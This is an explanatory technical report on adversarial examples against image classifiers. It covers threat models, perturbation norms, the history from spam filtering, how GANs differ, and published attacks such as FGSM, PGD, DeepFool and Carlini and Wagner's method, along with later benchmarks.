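# Adversarial examples, learned attackers and the confusion with generative adversarial networks

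## What an adversarial example is and what the attacker is assumed to know

An adversarial example is an input designed to make a trained machine-learning model give a wrong answer. Most of the research concerns image classifiers, which assign a picture one label from a fixed list, but spam filters, malware detectors and speech recognisers have the same weakness. The input often differs so little from an ordinary one that a person cannot tell them apart. The name dates from 2013, but spammers were already making such inputs before then.

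The usual illustration is a photograph of a panda. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) gave the photograph to GoogLeNet, a Google image classifier trained on the ImageNet collection of labelled pictures. According to the survey *Adversarial Examples* (2018), GoogLeNet classified it as "panda" with 57.7% confidence and, after the researchers added a faint pattern resembling coloured static, as "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence. The pattern changed no input value by more than 0.007, which on GoogLeNet's scale is about the smallest step that an 8-bit image file can record.

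Goodfellow explains in *Deep Learning Adversarial Examples* that the researchers changed the 32-bit numbers that go into the network, and that the change was too small to alter the 8-bit picture they published. Captions usually leave this out. The two printed pandas look identical partly because their image files are identical. To repeat the trick, an attacker would have to write numbers directly into the network's input, which requires much more access than most attackers have.

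### Classifier, loss and input gradient

A classifier is a function $f$ that takes $m$ numbers and returns one of $k$ labels. For a colour photograph, the $m$ numbers are the red, green and blue brightness of every pixel, usually scaled to run from 0 to 1. A neural network first uses its weights, written $\theta$, to turn the input into $k$ raw scores called logits, one per label. A function called the softmax then turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials, so that logits of 2.0, 1.0 and 0.1 become 66%, 24% and 10%. The network returns the label with the highest probability, and that probability is the "confidence" in the panda example. Labels given with 99% confidence are not guaranteed to be right 99% of the time.

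The loss, $J(\theta, x, y)$, measures how badly the output for input $x$ fits the label $y$. A common choice is the cross-entropy loss, which is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to $y$. For the clean panda image and the label "panda", the loss is 0.55. For the adversarial image, the network assigns 99.3% to "gibbon", so "panda" gets at most 0.7% and the loss is at least 4.96.

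Training lowers the loss by changing the weights, $\theta$. At each step, the training program computes the gradient of the loss with respect to $\theta$, which lists how fast the loss would rise or fall as each weight moves, and adjusts the weights to reduce the loss. An attacker instead keeps the weights fixed and computes the gradient with respect to the input, $\nabla_x J(\theta, x, y)$. Each entry is the rate at which the loss would rise if the corresponding input value increased slightly. Backpropagation, the standard algorithm for computing training gradients, also computes the input gradient with little computation.

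OpenAI's *Attacking machine learning with adversarial examples* (2017) explains the idea with a picture of an airplane. The attacker finds the direction in which small changes make "cat" more probable, then changes the picture slightly in that direction. The post also explains why attackers use the loss or the probabilities and not the label alone. If a model returns "99.9% airplane, 0.1% cat", a tiny change in the picture slightly changes those numbers, so the attacker can tell which changes make "cat" more probable. If the model returns only "airplane", the attacker usually can't tell, because a tiny change rarely alters the label. The panda's perturbation was made with the fast gradient sign method, which takes a single step along the signs of the input gradient.

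### Two ways to state the problem

Researchers write the attacker's task in two forms. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, asked for the smallest perturbation $\delta$ that produces a chosen label $l$:

$$\min_{\delta}\ \|\delta\|_2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x+\delta)=l, \quad x+\delta \in [0,1]^m$$

The double bars stand for the size of the perturbation, and the last condition keeps every pixel within its legal range. The task is trivial if the classifier already gives $x$ the label $l$. Otherwise it is hard to solve exactly for a neural network, so Szegedy and colleagues approximated the solution. An attacker who does not care which mistake the classifier makes can replace the first condition with $f(x+\delta)\neq y$, where $y$ is the true label.

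The other form fixes the size in advance. The attacker gets a budget, $\epsilon$, and looks for the highest loss within it:

$$\max_{\delta}\ J(\theta, x+\delta, y) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon, \quad x+\delta \in [0,1]^m$$

To make the model predict a chosen wrong label $t$, the attacker minimises $J(\theta, x+\delta, t)$ under the same limits. The review *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) formulates targeted attacks this way.

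Biggio, Corona and colleagues made an early argument for the budget form in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (2013, reposted 2017), which dealt with malware detection. They pointed out that an attack that barely crosses the line between "malicious" and "legitimate" is fragile, because the defender can undo it by shifting the threshold slightly. A sensible attacker would therefore use the whole allowance to push the classifier's score as far past the line as possible.

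The smallest-perturbation form gives a distance for each image, and an adversarial example exists within the budget exactly when that distance is at most $\epsilon$. The true robust accuracy at that budget is the share of test images that the classifier labels correctly and that have no adversarial example within $\epsilon$. In practice nobody can search the whole region around an image, so a published robust accuracy is normally the share of images still classified correctly after one particular attack, and a better attack can only lower it.

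High loss is also slightly different from a wrong label. If a network gives the true label 40% and two others 30% each, its answer is correct and the loss is 0.92. If it gives the true label 45% and a single other label 55%, its answer is wrong, yet the loss is only 0.80. Attackers want a wrong label, but they maximise the loss as a stand-in because it has a usable gradient.

Neither formula covers everything that people call an adversarial example. In *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, Goodfellow (2018) prefers a definition based on the attacker's intention, with no mention of small changes. He says he coined the term while helping to write Szegedy and colleagues' paper. His example is a phone photograph of an apple in a mesh bag, a setting he chose because it would confuse a model. He also counts failed attempts. If only successful inputs qualified, he notes, the error rate on adversarial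 examples would be 100% by definition, and nobody could use it to compare two classifiers. NIST, the United States standards agency, reserves the term in its glossary for modified inputs that do cause an error. Goodfellow's usage is more convenient for measuring defences, so this report follows it.

### Measuring the size of a change

A norm is a rule for turning a list of changes into a single size, and three of them dominate this literature. The $\ell_0$ norm counts how many values changed. (Strictly it is not a norm, but everyone calls it one.) The $\ell_2$ norm is ordinary straight-line distance: square each change, add the squares and take the root. The $\ell_\infty$ norm is the largest single change, whatever happens to the other values. Take an image of just three grey pixels, each with brightness 0.5, and three ways of altering it:

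| Change to the three pixels | $\ell_0$ | $\ell_2$ | $\ell_\infty$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| +0.3, 0, −0.4 | 2 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| +0.2, −0.2, +0.2 | 3 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| 0, 0, −0.45 | 1 | 0.45 | 0.45 |

No two columns rank the rows in the same order. An $\ell_0$ budget of 1 allows only the last change, and an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 0.2 allows only the middle one, so a budget has to be stated with its norm. The sizes under different norms differ more in full-size images. A picture of 224 by 224 pixels in three colours has 150,528 input values. If every value changes by 8/255, a common $\ell_\infty$ budget, the $\ell_2$ size of the change is about 12.

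$\ell_\infty$ has become the usual choice for images, and Goodfellow's lecture gives a reason using numbers from MNIST, a standard collection of small handwritten digits. In his comparison, the closest pair of digits with different labels, a 4 and a 9, were 2.83 apart in $\ell_2$. Random noise of up to 0.3 per pixel, which leaves a 4 clearly recognizable, had an $\ell_2$ size of 4.8. An $\ell_2$ limit large enough to allow this harmless noise would therefore also let the attacker turn a real 4 into a real 9, and a classifier would be right to change its answer. Under $\ell_\infty$, the noise has a size of 0.3 and the closest pair is 0.76 apart, so a limit can allow the noise without letting the attacker turn one digit into the other. The $\ell_\infty$ limit stops the attacker from concentrating the whole change on the few pixels that would erase or draw a pen stroke.

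Goodfellow explains the perturbation budget as a way to test a classifier on inputs that nobody has labelled. Paying people to label each input is slow and expensive, so researchers assume that every point within the budget of a labelled image shares its label. He says the budget should be as large as that assumption allows, and he calls it a misconception that the perturbation has to be small so that people will not notice it, as many accounts say. He describes the resulting contest as a toy game that is useful for basic research because it is clear and very hard for the defender to win, but not as a model of real-world security.

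### What the attacker wants, knows and may change

How serious a successful attack is depends on what the attacker knew and could do. Security engineers write down their assumptions about this as a threat model. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the taxonomy published by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) as AI 100-2, is the current reference. It classifies attacks on predictive systems, which include classifiers, by the stage of learning at which they happen and by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge.

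The taxonomy lists three broad goals for an attacker: to stop others from using a system (an availability breakdown), to make it produce wrong outputs (an integrity violation), or to extract private information from it (a privacy compromise). It also lists six capabilities. Five are control over the training data, the model's parameters, the test inputs or the source code, and the ability to send the model queries. The sixth, "label limit", is actually a restriction, in which the attacker cannot choose the labels of the training samples they tamper with. The taxonomy classes adversarial examples as "evasion", an integrity violation that the attacker commits after deployment by controlling the test inputs. In data poisoning, the attacker instead corrupts the training data, which changes what the model learns.

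An evasion attack is untargeted if any wrong label will do, and targeted if the attacker chooses which wrong label the model should give. The panda attack is untargeted, because its formula raises the loss for the true label without using the label "gibbon". Szegedy and colleagues chose the wrong label first, so their attack was targeted. Goodfellow gives the example of a face-recognition lock on a secure building, where an intruder gains nothing if the system mistakes them for a random stranger and has to pass for one of the people with access.

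NIST's white-box attacker knows everything about the system, including its architecture and training data. In this report, "white-box" means access to the weights, since that is what matters for computing an input gradient. Few real attackers have this access. Vassilev and colleagues defend the assumption as a way of testing a system against the worst case, which is reasonable because a defence that holds against someone with the weights should also hold against someone without them. A black-box attacker knows little or nothing about the system but can often send it inputs and observe the answers. A gray-box attacker's knowledge falls between the two.

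Goodfellow complains that papers use "black box" for different degrees of access. Some attackers can send unlimited queries and others none. Some receive the full list of probabilities, which reveals much more than the label alone, and some know the architecture but not the weights. He also asks whether the attacker or the defender moves first, which papers often don't state. When the attacker has to commit first, the defender can train on the attack and usually wins. When the defender commits first, as white-box attacks always assume, the attacker can study the finished defence and adapt to it. Goodfellow gives this as the main reason that the problem remains unsolved.

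The permitted change depends on the kind of input. For images, the limit is nearly always on the norm of the change, because a norm is easy to compute. A malicious PDF must remain a working PDF and still carry its exploit, so Biggio and colleagues let their attacker add objects to a file but not remove them. A spammer can reword a message, but it must still advertise the product.

Real attackers may ignore norms. Vassilev and colleagues describe a study of a commercial phishing-page detector in which researchers examined 4,600 samples that the image classifier had marked as uncertain and found 100 adversarial examples. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred the images rather than computing gradients. One detector is weak evidence about attackers in general, but the finding supports Goodfellow's warning that the norm-budget game and applied security are different subjects.

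### From spam filters to image classifiers

The first systematic treatment was of spam filtering, which *Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) modelled as a game between two players, Classifier and Adversary. The filter was naive Bayes, a simple method in which each feature of a message, such as the presence of a word, raises or lowers a running score for "spam". Each possible alteration to a message lowers the score by a known amount and has a known cost to the spammer. When a message scores above the filter's threshold, Adversary looks for the cheapest set of alterations that would bring the score down to the threshold. If that set costs more than a delivered message is worth, Adversary leaves the message unchanged. The smallest-perturbation problem, posed nine years later, has the same form but uses the $\ell_2$ norm in place of the spammer's costs.

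Dalvi and colleagues also worked out the filter's best reply, and in their experiments it could greatly outperform a filter trained in the ordinary way. But their model assumes that each player knows all of the other's parameters, which they concede is unlikely in practice.

Earlier work on evasion had covered linear classifiers, which add up weighted features as naive Bayes does, and a somewhat wider class with convenient geometry. Biggio and colleagues extended it to any classifier whose score has a gradient, including neural networks. Their main test used PDF files, represented by counts of about 100 keywords. They set each detector to raise false alarms on 0.5% of legitimate files. A linear support vector machine, which separates two classes with a flat boundary, then missed almost every malicious file after the attacker had added as few as 5 to 10 keywords.

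In a second version of the attack, the attacker knew the features and the type of classifier but had neither the trained model nor its training data. This attacker collected 100 files, used the target classifier to label them, trained a surrogate on those labels and attacked the surrogate instead. The success rate was only slightly lower than in the first version.

Neural networks at first seemed much harder to evade in these experiments, largely because the attacker's search was failing. Far from the boundary, the network's score was almost flat, so the gradient was close to zero and the search stalled. When Biggio and colleagues added a term that pulled the altered file towards known legitimate ones, the search no longer stalled and the attacks succeeded far more often.

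Szegedy and colleagues independently found the same vulnerability in a setting that attracted far more attention. They started with photographs that AlexNet, a network trained on ImageNet, classified correctly, and altered them until it classified every one as an ostrich. The average distortion across 64 examples was 0.0065 on the 0-to-1 scale, less than two of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary image file. For every network they studied and every image they tried, they found an adversarial example that was hard to distinguish from the original by eye. Many of the examples also fooled other networks, including some trained on entirely different images.

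Spammers had been slipping past filters for a decade, but adversarial examples still surprised people, partly because of the timing. Goodfellow recalls that until shortly before, nearly any input could fool an object-recognition model, and researchers were more surprised when recognition worked than when it failed. Around 2013, models began to match human scores on several benchmarks. Those scores measure performance on test images drawn from the same source as the training images, not on inputs that someone has searched for. Still, it was natural to assume that a model that matched people on photographs would not fail because of a change people cannot see.

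The second, more technical reason was that researchers had assumed a network that labels a picture correctly will also label nearly identical pictures correctly, since an imperceptible change does not turn one object into another. Tests with random noise seemed to support this. Szegedy and colleagues added noise to MNIST digits with a standard deviation of 1, as large as the whole brightness range, and the classifier still got 51% of them right, although the digits were hardly readable. Adversarial perturbations averaging about 0.06 reduced accuracy to zero. Such perturbations existed for practically every image, but random sampling almost never found them, so years of ordinary testing had not revealed them.

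### Generators, discriminators and the word "model"

In 2014 Ian Goodfellow, one of the co-authors of Szegedy's paper, introduced a second idea with "adversarial" in its name. A generative adversarial network, or GAN, is a way of training a network to produce realistic data. Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues, in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, train two networks against each other. The generator $G$ turns random numbers $z$ into samples, for instance images. The discriminator $D$ receives a sample and returns the probability that it came from the real data and not from the generator. They play the game

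$$\min_G \max_D \ \mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_{\text{data}}}[\log D(x)] + \mathbb{E}_{z\sim p_z}[\log(1-D(G(z)))]$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ denotes an average, over real data in the first term and over random inputs to the generator in the second. The discriminator raises the total by giving real samples a high probability and generated ones a low probability, and the generator lowers it by producing samples that pass for real. The paper compares the two to counterfeiters and police. With unlimited capacity the game has a unique solution, at which the generator reproduces the data distribution exactly and the discriminator returns 1/2 for everything. Both networks change throughout, and the aim is a good generator. An adversarial example needs no generator, only an input and a classifier that has already finished training.

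The word "model" is ambiguous in this field. Biggio and colleagues use "adversary model" to mean a list of assumptions about the attacker's goal, knowledge and capability. Vassilev and colleagues use "adversarial model" in much the same way, but in the NIST glossary, under "shadow model", an "attack model" is trained on data. In a given paper, "attacker model" may therefore mean either a set of assumptions or a trained model.

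From here on, "threat model" means the assumptions about the attacker, never a neural network. An attack is the procedure that produces adversarial examples. An attacker network is a network trained to produce them, whatever name it has in the original paper. A surrogate is a model that the attacker holds and attacks in place of the real target. "Adversarial training" means training a classifier on adversarial examples, and "GAN training" means training a generator against a discriminator.

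## Computing a perturbation from the classifier's gradients

An attacker who has the classifier's weights can compute the input gradient at any image and use it to choose how to change each pixel. Researchers usually measure this computation in passes through the network. A forward pass turns an input into logits and a loss, and a backward pass turns that loss into a gradient, so every gradient requires one pass of each kind. The attacks that researchers devised between 2013 and 2017 need from one to about 200,000 gradients per image.

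### L-BFGS and the penalty method

Szegedy and colleagues wanted the smallest perturbation that gives an image a chosen label $l$. Since a label has no usable gradient, they replaced that condition with a loss term:

$$\min_{\delta}\ c\,\|\delta\| + J(\theta, x+\delta, l) \quad \text{subject to} \quad x+\delta\in[0,1]^m$$

They minimised this sum with L-BFGS, a general-purpose algorithm that estimates the curvature of a function from its recent gradients, in a version that keeps every pixel within its legal range. The constant $c$ sets the price of perturbation relative to loss. If $c$ is very large, the cheapest choice is to leave the image alone, and if it is very small, the image can move as far as the loss requires. The attacker repeats the whole minimisation for different values of $c$ and keeps the largest one that still produces the label $l$. (The paper says the smallest, which would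 be right if $c$ multiplied the loss instead, as it does in later attacks.)

This procedure would give the exact answer if the loss were convex, with a single valley, but a neural network's loss has many valleys, so the result is an approximation. It still produced the MNIST perturbations of about 0.06 per pixel that reduced accuracy to zero. A plain linear classifier was about as easy to attack as the small networks. Heavily penalizing large weights during training raised the average change needed against the linear classifier to 0.14, but also raised the classifier's ordinary test error from 7.4% to 20%.

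The method was slow. In *DeepFool*, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015) timed it on a 2015 laptop, where it took more than 50 seconds to attack one image from CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny colour photographs in ten classes.

### One step along the signs of the gradient

Goodfellow and colleagues derived a much cheaper attack, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), from the simplest possible classifier. Suppose a score $s(x) = w\cdot x + b$ decides between two labels, one for positive scores and the other for negative ones. Changing the input by $\delta$ changes the score by

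$$w\cdot\delta = \sum_{i=1}^{m} w_i\delta_i$$

If no input may change by more than $\epsilon$, each term in the sum can be minimised separately by setting $\delta_i = -\epsilon\,\text{sign}(w_i)$. This lowers the score by $\epsilon\sum_i|w_i|$, which is $\epsilon$ times the number of inputs times the average size of a weight.

Suppose a linear classifier has 1,000 inputs, each with a weight of +0.1 or −0.1, and gives an image a score of +0.8. The attacker lowers every input that has a positive weight by 0.01 and raises every other input by 0.01. Each change lowers the score by only 0.001, but together they lower it by 1.0, so the score becomes −0.2 and the label flips. If the same changes had random signs, most of them would cancel, and the score would typically move by $0.001\times\sqrt{1000}$, or about 0.03. A random change in the score would have to land 25 standard deviations from its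 average to flip the label. Both perturbations are the same size, 0.01 in $\ell_\infty$ and 0.32 in $\ell_2$. The attacker's change in the score grows in proportion to the number of inputs, while the random change grows with its square root, so a larger image with weights of the same size would widen the gap.

A neural network is not linear, but close to a given image its loss behaves roughly as if it were:

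$$J(\theta, x+\delta, y) \approx J(\theta, x, y) + \delta\cdot\nabla_x J(\theta, x, y)$$

The input gradient now plays the part of the weights. The attacker wants the loss to rise, so the best change under this approximation is

$$x_{\text{adv}} = x + \epsilon\,\text{sign}(\nabla_x J(\theta, x, y))$$

The fast gradient sign method takes one forward pass and one backward pass. It uses the sign of the gradient because the perturbation budget is in $\ell_\infty$, which lets every pixel move by the full $\epsilon$ whether its gradient is large or small. Under an $\ell_2$ budget, the best step would follow the gradient itself. For a targeted attack, the attacker computes the gradient of the loss for the target label and subtracts the step instead of adding it.

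For logistic regression, a linear classifier with two labels, FGSM finds the exact worst-case perturbation within the budget. Goodfellow and colleagues trained such a classifier to tell handwritten 3s from 7s, and FGSM raised its error rate from 1.6% to 99% at a budget of 0.25. On all ten MNIST digits at the same budget, the error rate under attack was 99.9% for a linear softmax classifier and 89.4% for a maxout network, whose units each return the largest of several linear functions. The maxout network's average confidence on the images it misclassified was 97.6%. A convolutional maxout network misclassified 87.15% of attacked CIFAR-10 images at a budget of 0.1.

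These 2014 figures are mainly of historical interest. The networks had no defences, and a change of 0.25 on MNIST is plainly visible, although the digits stay readable. The CIFAR-10 budget applies to images rescaled to a standard deviation of roughly 0.5, so it can't be compared directly with the 8/255 used in later papers.

### Many small steps with a projection

FGSM relies on a gradient that is accurate only near the original image. In *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) tested FGSM on all 50,000 ImageNet validation images with Inception v3, a Google classifier. Changing each pixel value by at most 2 brightness levels out of 255 halved the accuracy. Raising the limit to 32 made little further difference, and accuracy approached zero only at 128, where people couldn't recognise the pictures either.

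Their remedy was the basic iterative method, which takes many steps of one brightness level each, computes a new gradient after every step, and clips the result so that no pixel differs from its original value by more than $\epsilon$. They used 10 steps for $\epsilon = 8$ and 20 steps for $\epsilon = 16$. When $\epsilon$ was below 48, the method misled the classifier more often than FGSM did.

The difference is much larger in targeted attacks. In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) gave each ImageNet picture a randomly chosen wrong label as its target and searched for the smallest budget at which each method produced that label. FGSM succeeded at some budget on 2% of the pictures, and the iterative version on 99%.

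Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, recognised the iterative method as projected gradient descent (PGD), a standard algorithm for optimising within limits, and started it from a random point inside the budget instead of from the image itself. The update is

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\big(x^t + \alpha\,\text{sign}(\nabla_x J(\theta, x^t, y))\big)$$

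where $\alpha$ is the step size and $\Pi$, the projection, returns the nearest permitted point. For an $\ell_\infty$ budget the projection just clips each pixel to its own range. The following example has three pixels, a budget of 8 levels and a step of 4, with invented gradient signs:

| | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original value | 100 | 50 | 250 |
| Permitted range | 92 to 108 | 42 to 58 | 242 to 255 |
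| Random start | 103 | 44 | 252 |
| Gradient signs there | + | − | + |
| First step | 107 | 40 | 256 |
| Projection | 107 | 42 | 255 |
| New gradient signs | + | + | − |
| Second step | 111 | 46 | 251 |
| Projection | 108 | 46 | 251 |

The third pixel's range stops at 255 because the image file cannot hold a brighter value. The values of pixels 2 and 3 reverse direction in the second step because their gradients have changed sign. FGSM computes only one gradient, so it cannot make this correction.

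Mądry and colleagues compared the two attacks on a CIFAR-10 network trained on adversarial examples to make it harder to fool. The network classified 87.3% of ordinary images correctly. At a budget of 8/255, it classified 56.1% correctly under FGSM, 50.0% under 7 steps of PGD and 45.8% under 20 steps. Testing it with FGSM alone would have overstated its robust accuracy by at least ten percentage points. Mądry and colleagues also note an extreme case, in which an earlier paper reported 70% accuracy under FGSM at a budget of 0.7. An attacker who can change every pixel by more than 0.5 can turn any picture into the same uniform grey, so the true accuracy must have been far below 70%.

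Random starts matter because the loss has many separate peaks within the budget, and a single run climbs only one. On MNIST, a similarly trained network had 93.2% accuracy against one run of 40 steps and 89.3% against 20 runs of 100 steps each (2,000 gradients per image).

To look for much higher peaks in the loss, Mądry and colleagues took five images from each dataset and restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each image. The runs ended far apart, but those for the same image reached very similar losses, with no outliers. Mądry and colleagues conjectured that no attack using only gradients of the loss would do significantly better than PGD, though they acknowledged that isolated higher peaks might exist where gradient methods rarely find them. The experiment also measured the loss rather than whether the predicted label changed, which is what matters to an attacker.

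### DeepFool and the nearest boundary

PGD needs a budget before it can start. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues had already worked on the other form of the problem, finding the smallest change that alters the label at all. For a linear score the answer is a formula. The boundary between the two labels is flat, and the shortest way to it is straight across:

$$\delta = -\frac{s(x)}{\|w\|_2^2}\,w$$

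In the example with 1,000 inputs, $\|w\|_2^2$ is 10 and the score is 0.8, so each input has to change by 0.008 to reach the boundary. The FGSM step of 0.01 was a quarter larger than that.

DeepFool applies the same formula to a neural network by treating the network as linear around the current image. Since the real boundary is curved, one step usually lands short of it or beyond it, and the attacker repeats the calculation from the new point until the label changes. Newton's method finds the zeros of a function in the same way. Finally, the attacker multiplies the whole perturbation by 1.02 to push the image across the boundary rather than leave it there.

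With more than two labels, the attacker has to decide which boundary is nearest. Let $s_k$ be the network's score for label $k$ and $y$ the current label. For every other label, DeepFool divides the gap in scores by the rate at which the gap can close:

$$\frac{|s_k - s_y|}{\|\nabla_x s_k - \nabla_x s_y\|_2}$$

The label with the smallest ratio has the nearest boundary. This label may not have the second-highest score, because a small score gap that closes slowly can take a larger perturbation to close than a wide gap that closes quickly. As written, the algorithm needs a separate backward pass for each label in every iteration, but Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found that fewer than three iterations were normally enough.

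On one CIFAR-10 network, the average DeepFool perturbation was 2.3% of the size of the image in $\ell_2$. L-BFGS perturbations averaged 2.4% and took more than 45 times as long to compute. FGSM was about six times faster than DeepFool, but its perturbations were five times as large. The size comparison is somewhat unfair to FGSM, since it is an $\ell_\infty$ attack and the researchers gave it the same budget for every image, large enough to fool the network on 90% of them. When they measured both attacks in $\ell_\infty$, FGSM's perturbations on the same network were three times as large as DeepFool's.

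DeepFool moves towards the boundary that appears nearest at each step and doesn't backtrack, so it can miss a closer one. Croce and Hein built on it in *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (2019). Their attack, FAB, adds steps back towards the original image and random restarts, each starting at half the distance of the best perturbation found so far. Each iteration takes two forward passes and one backward pass.

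### Carlini and Wagner's margin loss

Carlini and Wagner returned to the penalty method of 2013 and tested alternatives for each of its parts. Their $\ell_2$ attack solves

$$\min_{\delta}\ \|\delta\|_2^2 + c\cdot g(x+\delta), \qquad g(x') = \max\Big(\max_{i\neq t} Z(x')_i - Z(x')_t,\ -\kappa\Big)$$

where $Z(x')_i$ is the logit for label $i$ and $t$ is the target label. The inner difference is a margin, the amount by which the strongest rival leads the target. If the true label has a logit of 5 and the target has 2, the margin is 3. With $\kappa$ set to 0, $g$ reaches zero as soon as the target draws level, and after that only the first term matters, which shrinks the perturbation. A larger $\kappa$ keeps the pressure on until the target leads by that amount, for attackers who want a confident mistake.

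The obvious alternative was cross-entropy, which Szegedy and colleagues had used. Carlini and Wagner objected to it because the constant $c$ has to balance the two terms throughout the search, which works only if the loss changes at a fairly steady rate. They found that the target's logit changes almost linearly on the straight line from an image to its adversarial example, but the softmax turns this into a probability that barely changes at first and then rises steeply. They report an average gradient of $2^{-20}$, about one millionth, near the original image and 1/2 at the closest adversarial example. A $c$ large enough to start the search is therefore about a million times too large near the boundary, where it makes the loss outweigh the distance term and leads to an unnecessarily large perturbation.

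A classifier with only two labels gives nearly the same numbers. If the true label leads by $z$ logits, the cross-entropy loss is $\ln(1+e^{-z})$, and it rises at a rate of $1/(1+e^{z})$ as the lead shrinks. The rate is 0.0000008 when the lead is 14 and 0.5 when the two logits are equal. The margin falls by one for every logit of lead lost, at every point in the search.

This explanation fits some of the losses Carlini and Wagner tried better than others. Three losses built on raw probabilities failed on roughly half of the MNIST images when the target was random, much as the argument predicts. Cross-entropy always succeeded, although Carlini and Wagner call it the worst performer, and its perturbations were about 25% larger than those of the margin loss. Targeted cross-entropy uses the logarithm of the target's probability, which is steep when that probability is tiny, so its gradient need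 not vanish at the start. Vanishing gradients are a more serious problem for untargeted FGSM and PGD, which use the cross-entropy of the true label, when the classifier is very sure of a correct answer.

Rounding is another reason to prefer logits. If a network's logits are large enough, 32-bit arithmetic rounds its probabilities to exactly 0 and 1. The gradient of the cross-entropy is then exactly 0, so L-BFGS cannot take a step. A margin on the logits still has a usable gradient. Defensive distillation, which made logits about a hundred times larger, had seemed strong partly because the cross-entropy gradient was rounded to 0.

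Carlini and Wagner also changed how the attack keeps pixels between 0 and 1. Clipping can leave the search stuck, because a pixel past its limit no longer affects the loss, so its gradient is zero. They instead wrote each altered pixel as $\tfrac12(\tanh(w_i)+1)$, which lies between 0 and 1 for any number $w_i$, and let the optimiser adjust $w_i$. They then rounded every pixel to a whole brightness level. If rounding undid the attack, they changed pixels one level at a time until it worked again. Unlike the panda perturbation, theirs therefore survived being saved as an ordinary image file.

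This attack takes far more computation than FGSM. Carlini and Wagner computed 200,000 gradients for each image, running 10,000 steps for each of 20 values of $c$, though 1,000 steps usually came within 5% of the best result. Even so, no attack took more than a few minutes. When they counted only the easiest wrong label for each image, the average $\ell_2$ perturbation was 0.17 on CIFAR-10 and 1.36 on MNIST, compared with 0.85 and 2.11 for DeepFool.

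The advantage was much smaller in $\ell_\infty$. Penalising the largest change directly doesn't work well, because the gradient acts on only one pixel at a time and the search alternates between two large changes. Carlini and Wagner instead penalised every change above a threshold, and lowered the threshold by 10% whenever all the changes fit under it. With random targets on CIFAR-10, their largest change averaged 0.013, while repeated sign steps averaged 0.014 with about a tenth of the computation. For the easiest wrong labels, the sign steps had a slightly smaller average, 0.0078 against 0.0092.

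### Fixed budgets and smallest perturbations

FGSM and PGD are fixed-budget attacks, which test whether each image can be made to fool the classifier at one value of $\epsilon$. L-BFGS, DeepFool and Carlini and Wagner's attack are minimum-norm attacks, which look for the smallest perturbation that fools it. Suppose a minimum-norm attack fools a classifier on four images at distances of 0.01, 0.02, 0.05 and 0.09. Two of the images remain correctly classified at a budget of 0.03, and one at 0.06, so a single run gives a curve of robust accuracy at every budget. PGD has to be run again for each point on the curve. A better attack can only lower the curve, as with any published robust accuracy.

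Most published results still come from fixed-budget attacks, and researchers keep finding weaknesses in PGD. In *SDM*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2026) studied images on which PGD reaches a high loss without changing the label. In one example, PGD's perturbation reached a loss of 1.196 but failed, while another perturbation of the same image fooled the classifier with a loss of only 1.057. They estimate that this affects 1.5% to 3% of images. On one CIFAR-10 network, PGD failed on 190 images on which a version of Carlini and Wagner's attack succeeded.

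Sequential difference maximization (SDM) maximises the probability of the strongest wrong label minus that of the true label. The first stage lowers the true label's probability, and each later stage lowers that of one of the other leading labels, so that the lost probability goes to the strongest wrong label. A search of 100 steps consists of two cycles of five stages, with ten steps in each stage. Objectives based on probabilities, like SDM's, did badly in Carlini and Wagner's tests, but SDM uses only the gradient's sign at each step, as PGD does, so a tiny gradient does no harm unless it rounds to zero.

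SDM succeeded on an average of 54.3% of images against four adversarially trained versions of one CIFAR-10 network. That was 5.0 percentage points more than PGD and 4.2 more than Auto-PGD (APGD), a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size. Carlini and Wagner's attack already provided most of that gain, averaging 52.5% in the same tests with the same budget. SDM's lead over APGD also disappears at large budgets. At 16/255 on CIFAR-10, APGD succeeded on 92.9% of images and SDM on 92.6%.

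The stronger argument for SDM is that it needs less computation. On CIFAR images it came within 0.25 percentage points of AutoAttack, the standard test battery, with 15% to 20% of the computation. On a large ImageNet model the two attacks succeeded on 70.3% and 70.5% of images, but SDM took 3 hours on one graphics processor while AutoAttack took 112. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they chose the numbers of cycles, stages and steps by trial and error. They did this on some of the same networks and datasets they used in the final comparison, so the margins may be smaller on others.

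Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, argue against testing classifiers at only one budget, because their ranking depends on the budget. When they varied the budget, 17 of their 20 CIFAR-10 models moved by at least five places in the $\ell_2$ ranking, and all ten ImageNet models moved by at least two places in the $\ell_\infty$ ranking.

Scionis and colleagues propose combining several minimum-norm attacks and keeping the smallest perturbation any of them finds for each image. One of the attacks is a new form of APGD that adjusts its budget as it runs, shrinking it after a success and enlarging it after a failure. An algorithm divides a fixed number of passes among the attacks by repeatedly adding whichever run gives the most improvement per pass. They chose the combinations on 17 models and tested them on 13 others, with 4,000, 8,000 or 12,000 passes per image,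 counting forward and backward passes separately.

They scored each combination by how close its whole curve came to the best curve that all the attacks in their collection could produce together. With 12,000 passes, the combinations matched or beat AutoAttack on all 13 test models in $\ell_1$ (the sum of the absolute changes), on 12 in $\ell_2$ and on 10 in $\ell_\infty$. In $\ell_2$, they matched or beat it on 12 models with only 4,000 passes, while AutoAttack used up to 7,566 at a single budget.

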